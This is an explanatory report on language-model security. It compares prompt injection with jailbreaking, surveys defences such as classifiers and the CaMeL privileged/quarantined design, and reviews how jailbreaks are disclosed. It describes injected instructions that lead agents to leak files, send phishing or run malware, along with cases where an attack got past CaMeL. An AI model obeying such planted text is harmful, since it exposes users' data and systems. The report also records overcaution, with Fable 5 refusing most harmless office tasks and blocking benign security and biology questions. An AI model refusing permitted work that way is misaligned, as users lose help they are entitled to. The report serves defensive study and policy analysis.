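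These percentages don't measure what a successful attacker can do. An attack that makes an agent add a silly sentence to a summary can count the same as one that makes it send out a customer database. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, tests for the consequences. It gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether an attacker can steal data, plant ransomware or manipulate a system without permission. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. The company has a commercial reason to emphasize these successes, but they also show that a model that resists every attack on one benchmark can still fail on another.

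A deployer still has to repeat the test on its own application. Its agent may have different tools, private documents and permissions, which affect how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do.

### Testing the same models both ways

CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, measured the two weaknesses separately. To test for hijacking, evaluators gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material for those tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

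The evaluators tested for jailbreaking by making openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI, a US agency, had a political interest in the comparison because it was assessing a foreign competitor. But FAR.AI's jailbreak results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the following year were consistent with CAISI's. DeepSeek's models did badly on both of CAISI's tests, which might suggest that one test is enough to identify a poorly protected model.

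Claude Opus 5.5 shows that resistance to prompt injection doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse malicious users. It matched or beat Opus 5 on tests of whether an outsider could hijack it through prompt injection. But in tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. The coding and computer use tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, and the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A deployer that saw only the injection results could reasonably choose the model for an email assistant, but would not know how readily it helps a malicious customer.

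## Which defences does each framing favour, and who pays for them?

Misuse defences are meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help to the person who asks for it. Application defences are designed on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model, so they limit the damage it can then do. Developers build most of the misuse defences and deployers most of the application defences, but the burden also falls on other people, including honest users whose requests a classifier blocks by mistake.

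### How developers try to prevent misuse

Developers rely mainly on refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and verified access. They monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations, so that they can investigate or close an account. Under verified access, they check who customers are and what they do, then give those they approve a version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic used all of these defences for Claude Fable 5. At the launch in June 2026, it said the classifiers passed requests to an older, weaker model in less than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic to the model, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Vetted organizations could use the less restricted Mythos 5.

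Cybersecurity is difficult for classifiers because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic divides requests into four categories according to how much they could help each side.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water system | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
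| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying existing malware | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

A penetration tester and a criminal may type identical requests in the high-risk category. They differ in whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack, which a classifier can't detect from the text.

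Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A harmful request then has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less dangerous, because a technique that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only the harmless tasks in the margin. Anthropic counts the June 2026 bypass as one of these minor jailbreaks, but still retrained a classifier to block it.

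Users immediately noticed how broadly the model blocked requests. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an IBM team researching attack techniques, complaining that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection with security. The launch version also sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

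### Missed attacks and false alarms

An invented example shows why a cautious classifier inconveniences so many people. Suppose users send a million requests about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer can choose a narrow or a wide safety margin.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin: blocks 95% of harmful and 1% of harmless requests | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
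| Wide margin: blocks 99% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |

About 91% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier blocks only one harmless request in a hundred. This is because there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one.

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request it stops. That would be a very bad trade-off if the 40 requests were for insults, but it might be a good one if they were for help with shutting down hospitals.

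Monitoring whole accounts can reduce false alarms. Suppose each harmless user sends 20 requests, and each request has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked. Only about one such user in 1,000 would have three or more requests blocked, while almost everyone who sent 20 harmful requests would. The developer could therefore investigate accounts after the third block and bother few harmless users. In practice, the mistakes are not independent. A penetration tester would trigger the classifier repeatedly, and verified access is meant for such customers.

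A developer can also make the classifier more accurate or change its rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the biology classifier's instructions in detail and retraining it cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. The next version, Fable 5.1, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of that drop to a new rule that lets the public model look for software flaws but not write exploits for them.

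The trend continued in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, although it still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because a more lenient classifier would block fewer requests, just as a more accurate one would. Outsiders would also need to know how many harmful requests each version misses.

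Pogorelec also describes a way to offer the stronger model without vetting each customer. Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks fixes. Here Anthropic limits what the model does, which is how deployers usually protect their own applications.

### Designing an application for a model that can be fooled

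OWASP advises deployers to assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to follow the wrong instructions. It recommends limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The simplest measure for an email assistant is to remove its ability to send messages, or to let it send them only to colleagues. The deployer can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides which tools to use.

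The deployer can require a person's approval before the assistant does something risky. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests three tiers. The assistant could list calendar events after a basic check, but would need a quick confirmation for some changes to the user's own files and stronger approval to send an email or transfer money. Asking for approval every time would be less safe, because people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading them.

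Output checks address the remaining risks. A hidden line telling the reader to forward a document could end up in the assistant's summary, where an employee might mistake it for a genuine instruction. Software can check the summary for such lines and suspicious links before anyone sees it.

A deployer could instead buy a classifier that detects prompt injections. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security, since attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. Attackers who want weapons instructions will do the same. But a deployer can often remove the tool an attacker needs, which isn't an option for a chatbot's developer when the attacker needs only the chatbot's ability to write.

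### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, enforces limits of this kind with ordinary software outside the model. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

A "privileged" model sees only this request. It turns the request into a short program with three steps:

1. Get the last email.
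2. Ask a second model to find Bob's address in it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

The second, "quarantined" model reads the email but has no tools. A hidden instruction in the email to forward the user's files has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.

An attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. Willison's 2023 design, on which CaMeL builds, had this weakness. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each piece of data came from. Before the last step, the interpreter finds that the address came from an email, which anyone could have written, and checks the rules for sending messages. It can send the reminder if the address is on a trusted list, and otherwise ask the user.

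This protection makes the assistant less useful. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for agents. They also estimate that using two models roughly doubles model calls, and point out that someone has to write and maintain rules for every tool.

Unprotected agents fail some tasks too, so the completion rate alone does not show how much of the failure CaMeL causes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates with and without CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write a program to handle data it has not seen.

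In a separate test with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In all the remaining successful attacks, one agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, which then treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an extended version that passes such text through a separate channel. No attack succeeded against it, but it lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

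The averages combine very different results for different models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. In this test, a deployer who added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would have had fewer tasks completed and stopped no additional attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every frontier model in large tests. For a strong model, the main reason to use CaMeL is to protect against attacks that no benchmark includes yet.

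The real loss of usefulness could also be greater, because these tests used no rules about where data may go. CaMeL needs such rules to catch the false address in Willison's example, but each one can block something the user wanted.

Deployers who save effort by copying only part of CaMeL may not get the protection of the whole system. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on an agent's commands and found that it barely changed the attack success rate. That result applies only to the simplified version.

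### Why neither set replaces the other

CaMeL assumes that the user is honest. If the user asks for instructions for making a poison gas, the privileged model receives this as a trusted request, and there may be no tool call for the interpreter to stop. The harmful output is the text itself, so even a chatbot with no permissions could provide it.

A weapons classifier also does little to stop an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward the sales figures. Responding to the launch of Fable, Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint warns businesses in Security Magazine that "you should not outsource your security to the AI provider". Fable's classifiers don't prevent employees' assistants from having access to too many files.

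| Defence | Does it stop a chatbot from giving weapons instructions? | Does it stop an email assistant from leaking files? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and weapons classifiers | Often | No | The developer, and honest users whose requests they block |
| Account monitoring | Sometimes, after repeated attempts | Rarely, since the attacker may have no account | The developer, and customers who lose some privacy |
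| Verified access | It keeps the least restricted models from strangers | No | Customers who must apply, and those who don't qualify |
| Limited permissions | No | Yes, if the assistant can't send files out | The deployer and its users, who get a less capable assistant |
| CaMeL | No | Usually, with suitable rules | The deployer, through failed tasks, extra computing and upkeep |
| Human approval | No | Only if the person notices the problem | The user, who has to read the requests |

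The misuse safeguards that a developer builds into a model can also make a deployer's application worse by blocking harmless requests. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless office and travel tasks. They suspect that the model recognized a setting designed for prompt injection attacks and became overcautious, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use.

### Is safety a property of the model?

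The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers can do little about misuse by changing the model itself. Their March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, *AI safety is not a model property*, uses phishing as an example. A phishing email may only remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary office messages and marketing.

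This kind of misuse doesn't require a jailbreak, so even a model that nobody could jailbreak would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, to be where attackers use the output. They also favour monitoring, because an investigator can review hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps evidence of an actual attack, before deciding what the user intended.

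This resembles usual practice in safety engineering. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on what a model might do in any application.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The case for safeguards in the model is strongest when an output is dangerous in nearly any context. Very few people have a good reason to ask a public chatbot for complete, working instructions for a nerve agent, so a model can refuse without knowing who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that a few outputs of this kind, including sexual images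 of children, are exceptions to their argument.

They did not make an exception for biological weapons. They argued that the information was already on the internet, that the laboratory work was the hard part, and that only refusing all bioengineering requests would guarantee that a model did not help. The first point is less convincing now, because Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help that is not available elsewhere.

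The last part has held up much better. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and even after the August update it sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The company's example of the difficulty is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Narayanan and Kapoor had presented a refusal this broad as absurd, but Anthropic considered it an acceptable temporary drawback and set up a verification programme to supply the context the classifier lacks.

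### Who pays when a defence is missing?

A deployer has more reason to pay for defences against data leaks than for defences against misuse, because it bears much of the loss from a leak but little of the loss when its users harm strangers.

Suppose a filter costs a deployer $50,000 a year and prevents misuse that would, on average, do $500,000 in harm to outsiders and cost the deployer $10,000 in bad publicity. Society would be $460,000 better off with the filter, but the deployer would be $40,000 worse off, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it. If the same filter instead prevented $500,000 in losses from leaks of the deployer's own data, the company would buy it without outside pressure.

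Leaks also have externalities, since customers suffer when a company loses their data. But those customers can often find out which company was responsible and switch to a competitor, while the victim of a crime may never learn that the criminal used a chatbot.

#### Reputation

Bad publicity works best against failures that people can see, such as DPD's swearing chatbot. Reputation probably has more effect on the few large developers, since investigators could trace a major attack to one of their models, and that would make news worldwide.

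Publicity can also push developers towards weaker safeguards. Users see every false alarm, and a benchmark that counts refusals as failures gives cautious models low scores, while most missed attacks go unnoticed. Developers may also not want to look for these attacks. AI Snake Oil points out that a company that discovers a form of misuse it cannot prevent would have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use that way. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead testing for misuse.

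#### Law

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers had a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of misuse, since they profit from beneficial uses, but saw no legal tool to make them do so. As a start, they proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They referred to the "least cost avoider" principle, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. That is probably the model's developer when a jailbreak works on thousands of applications that share the model, but it is the deployer when an assistant has access to the payroll that it doesn't need.

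California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act have since required developers of the most capable models to manage catastrophic or systemic risks. Neither places the same duties on a shop that runs a chatbot on someone else's model. The export controls of June 2026 did cause a developer a loss over a jailbreak, but the size of that loss depended on how long the government kept the models offline, not on any measured harm.

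#### Contract terms

A developer can use its contracts to make customers more careful. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme for vetted security teams that limits access to approved internal users. Customers may not resell this access or build it into products for outsiders, and may test only systems they own or have permission to test. A customer who breaks these rules could lose a valuable tool, which may deter them more than the distant prospect of a lawsuit.

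But a contract protects outsiders only if the developer enforces it, and those who are harmed usually have no rights under it. The developer also has to keep its customers happy. After businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage of their data, the company developed a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. A customer has good reason to look for a stolen account or a dishonest employee, but less reason to spend money looking for harm to strangers, especially if finding it could create legal trouble.

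## How are jailbreaks reported and made public?

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. Jailbreaks have no common procedure. Depending on the company and the subject, a researcher may have to agree to keep the jailbreak secret indefinitely, may be free to publish after a fix, or may have no way to report it except a feedback button.

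### Coordinated disclosure in software

The finder sends the software's maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Both sides then keep the flaw secret during an embargo, usually a few months, while the maker prepares a fix. The maker then releases the fix with an advisory for customers that lists the affected versions and the steps for updating. The finder gets public credit and can publish too. Aim Security and Microsoft handled EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, in roughly this way in 2025.

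When a flaw affects many companies' products, or a company doesn't answer a report, the finder can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that since 1988 it has accepted reports, coordinated fixes among the affected companies, and helped run embargoes that end in a published advisory. No single company controls how the flaw is handled, so none can suppress it indefinitely.

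Some finders also set a deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a fix is ready. *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, from Bureau of AI, reports that Anthropic will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that its Claude models find in other organizations' software. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

AI has also made the timing of disclosure more important. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University quoted by Rowe in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, warns that generative AI can quickly turn published demonstration code into a working attack tool. Customers then have less time to install a fix after the advisory appears.

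### What changes when the flaw is a jailbreak

A security advisory does more good than harm when its readers can protect themselves, for example by installing a patch. The potential victims of a biological weapon have no patch to install, but a malicious reader can copy a published jailbreak straight into a chatbot. Publication can also raise a jailbreak's score on Anthropic's draft severity scale, which takes into account how easily attackers can find the technique.

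Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks.

The model's answers are a separate hazard, because correct weapons instructions still work after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. A researcher who attaches such answers to a report as proof is therefore sending dangerous material. By contrast, code that attacks a software flaw is mostly useless against the software once the company has updated it.

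It can also be hard to say when a jailbreak is fixed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an analysis written before ChatGPT's release that patches for machine learning systems often fix only part of the vulnerability, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained after the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 still misses a few attempts and blocks harmless requests more often. If the embargo ends when such a classifier goes live, attackers can use the published technique to find a variation that still works.

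CSET concluded that disclosures should focus on reducing the damage and should inform users as well as vendors. This is good advice for a company that runs an email assistant, because the company can remove some of the assistant's permissions, but it doesn't suit a weapons jailbreak, where the user may be the attacker. CSET also wanted researchers to supply more working demonstrations, partly because attacks on machine learning were brittle and often failed. Some jailbreaks have since become very reliable, including an old public one that worked almost every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People can misuse a working demonstration of such a jailbreak without further work.

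Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. If a researcher tells only one company and publishes after it responds, the other companies' customers can use the technique immediately. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. The researcher therefore has to find and contact every company that might be affected.

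Finally, testing for jailbreaks may violate a developer's usage policy, because a researcher has to ask for the very things it forbids. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that some terms of service also prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise in its general security bounty, but the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so someone who finds one can't be sure of protection.

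Researchers face a further legal risk when a flaw involves sexual images of children, because merely possessing such images can be a crime, even as evidence of the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what a researcher should do in this situation.

### The reporting channels in late 2026

Piao and colleagues found no channel for reporting security flaws of any kind at 36% of the AI vendors they studied. The largest developers all have some kind of channel, but they treat jailbreaks very differently.

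| Channel | Who can use it | Reward | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Participants sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic's bounty for weapons jailbreaks | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Up to $25,000 in May 2025 | Participants need Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
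| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
| Google's feedback function | Any user of the product | None | No confidentiality agreement, but no agreed date for publication either |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | None | The same as for Google |

#### Biological and other weapons

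OpenAI's programme began as a series of temporary campaigns. In the April 2026 edition, participants had to find one prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five biological safety questions in a new chat without setting off moderation. In July, OpenAI turned the campaigns into an ongoing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA for the April edition covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

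OpenAI can now pay more than three times as much for an exceptional security flaw as for a universal biological jailbreak, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Participants attacked classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. Some confidentiality is therefore reasonable, since a software company would also ask outside testers to keep quiet about an unreleased product. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants from disclosing "even resolved" jailbreaks without consent.

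Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone outside these programmes has nowhere to safely report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer. This is slightly too strong for Anthropic, which gives an email address for jailbreaks in its security bounty policy and asks for enough detail to replicate them. But the policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic's promises to researchers, such as a reply within three business days, apply to reports that the bounty excludes.

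#### Cyberattacks

Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks on the bug bounty platform HackerOne after the US government's export controls took Fable 5 offline. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and can also report it to other companies. The programme doesn't pay for submissions, but is otherwise close to ordinary coordinated disclosure.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, saying the company urgently needed to show the government that it had a credible process. The timing supports this explanation. But weapons may also need stricter rules, because a published recipe stays dangerous. That would justify keeping the recipe secret, but not necessarily the jailbreak's existence.

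#### Feedback buttons and email addresses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the product feedback function that Google recommends for jailbreaks. They could mark an answer with a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but got no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. A second form, for legal complaints, came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither let them describe a method, as opposed to one bad answer, though the method is the most important part of a report on a universal jailbreak.

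SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes problems with its models from its bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply. By Barton-Cooper's account, the report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one of them a redacted set of step-by-step instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. The company may have acted on the report without saying so, but a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether an embargo still serves a purpose.

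Reporting forms are inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on MITRE's. Developers told the researchers that a fix depends on knowing the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, which recipients need to know to decide what is urgent.

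### How much secrecy is justified?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone cause serious harm. They disagree with the companies about whom a researcher may tell before the fix and what the researcher may say after it.

A developer has some good reasons to want a jailbreak kept private even after fixing it. The fix may stop only the version of the attack in the report, and the technique may still work on a competitor's model. Outsiders also can't easily judge which details would help an attacker. A specialist might be able to rebuild the whole method from a description that seems harmless to someone else.

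These reasons for secrecy apply to prompts, methods and answers, but much less strongly to a company's conduct. Under an NDA that covers all communications, a participant could not reveal that a company took three months to reply, or that it rejected a report and then quietly fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that policymakers and the public therefore can't tell how common dangerous jailbreaks are or how quickly companies respond.

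Researchers can publish their general findings about jailbreaks without revealing the method. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has said that it has jailbroken every model it tested, and has given the rough number of hours that some of them took. This encourages attackers a little but doesn't give them instructions.

The restriction on telling other companies is the hardest to defend. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who has signed one of these NDAs may report the same jailbreak to a second developer. For example, a participant in OpenAI's programme might find a technique that also works on a Google model. If the NDA forbids telling Google, attackers who can no longer use the technique on OpenAI's model can switch to Google's, and the public is almost as exposed as before.

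Strict terms may also drive researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when payment isn't certain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. They also cite Anthropic's warning that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid way to report jailbreaks might sell them on the black market.

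There is little evidence on how many people stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical comments about OpenAI's April programme on the forum Hacker News, including one from a user who was interested in the subject but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". People who complain on a forum may not be typical, and nobody has published a count of qualified testers who declined to apply.

Companies may also prefer not to receive jailbreak reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a danger could help someone who later sued the developer for negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but later withdrew its support. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report for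 that reason. Liability could also encourage companies to accept reports, since a company that ignored a clear warning might look worse in court than one that acted on it.

### Better programmes at each company

In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute gave early official advice in *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It considered how far the practice of disclosing software vulnerabilities could be adapted to AI safeguards. It covered bounty programmes, which pay for reports, and disclosure programmes, which accept reports without paying. The advice drew on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and the institute's experience of judging a red-teaming contest.

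Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the main recommendations. A company should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should look for and deal with weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders. Unlike clicks on a thumbs-down button, reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique number for each one.

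The agencies warned that sorting reports takes a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. A company without mature security processes may mishandle the reports it collects. The agencies left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how public a programme should be.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA protect harmful answers and full prompts, provided that researchers can still inform governments and other affected developers, and can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. The two also want companies to publish their rubrics for grading reports, so that a specialist can check whether a jailbreak meets the criteria. They want programmes to run all year and cover both weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's switch to rolling applications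 in July partly meets that request.

Longpre and Appel had already called for legal protection in March 2025. Their post introduced a proposal by 34 authors from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne. Under its safe harbour, a company would commit not to take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its testing rules. The safe harbour would protect independent researchers, who have no contract giving them permission to test. The proposal included legal wording that developers could adopt.

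The proposal also included a standard report form, which covers the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and how often the bad output appears. Software reports rarely need the frequency, because many bugs appear every time someone follows the same steps. But a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, so a company that tries the prompt once could wrongly conclude that the report is false.

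### Sharing reports between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish figures on how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member usually reaches the others. Developers that aren't members may not learn of the report at all.

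FLARE-AI, a free tool released on 1 July 2026, instead lets the person who found the flaw notify everyone at once. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. On the form, the person first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities.

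The other answers determine which further questions appear. A short report needs six fields, while a detailed one can have up to 30. The tool produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and suggests where to send it. It doesn't store the report, and a researcher who wants to handle everything privately can just download the file.

People who find a jailbreak can report it to CERT/CC, which is part of the oldest section of the system for reporting software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign CVE numbers, although many jailbreaks are unlikely to qualify for one.

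*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the flaw-reporting tool at its release as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws. They left for future work whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Wide distribution also makes a leak more likely, because any organization that receives a working jailbreak could leak it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might target a store of unfixed flaws, or abuse the distribution system if it lacks proper access controls. A leak hardly matters if the jailbreak makes a chatbot rude, but if it unlocks weapons instructions, the researcher would need to send it only to recipients who can keep it secure.

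### An independent clearinghouse

Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone who could help fix a flaw, including the companies that supply data, host models or build applications. It would decide how long sensitive flaws stay under embargo and consider requests to extend that period.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more specialized clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade the reports with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay the finder a reward from a fund supported by the developers and help them publish. It would also publish statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

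The clearinghouse would solve the problem of the OpenAI participant who can't tell Google about a jailbreak, because it would tell both companies. Publishing repair times would also reward fast companies and embarrass slow ones without revealing how any attack worked.

The proposal leaves some difficult details open. The clearinghouse would need very good security because it would hold some of the world's most dangerous jailbreaks. Developers would pay for the rewards, and could threaten to leave if they disliked the grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also don't say how long the embargo should last, or what happens if two companies fix the jailbreak within a week and a third never does.

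### Which parts of software practice carry over?

A private report is useful for almost every flaw, but what can safely become public depends on who could use the information.

| Kind of flaw | Who should get the private report | What could become public after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant leak files | The application's builder, and builders of others with the same weakness | The full technical details, as with other software |
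| A jailbreak that makes a chatbot insult its user | The developer, for which a feedback form is enough | Everything; little depends on waiting for the fix |
| A jailbreak that gives strong help with cyberattacks | Every developer whose model it works on | Usually the technique, once those developers have blocked it |
| A universal jailbreak for biological weapons | Affected developers and a suitable government body, through a secure channel | That it existed, how serious it was and how long each developer took to fix it, but not the answers or the full prompts |

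Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of ordinary security flaws and of a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks and those tied to serious cyber or biological dangers. It treats most other problems with a model's behaviour separately. A flaw qualifies for advance notice only if it has a specific and feasible technical fix. That condition suits software flaws, but a universal jailbreak that nobody yet knows how to block would need secrecy even more than one with an easy fix.

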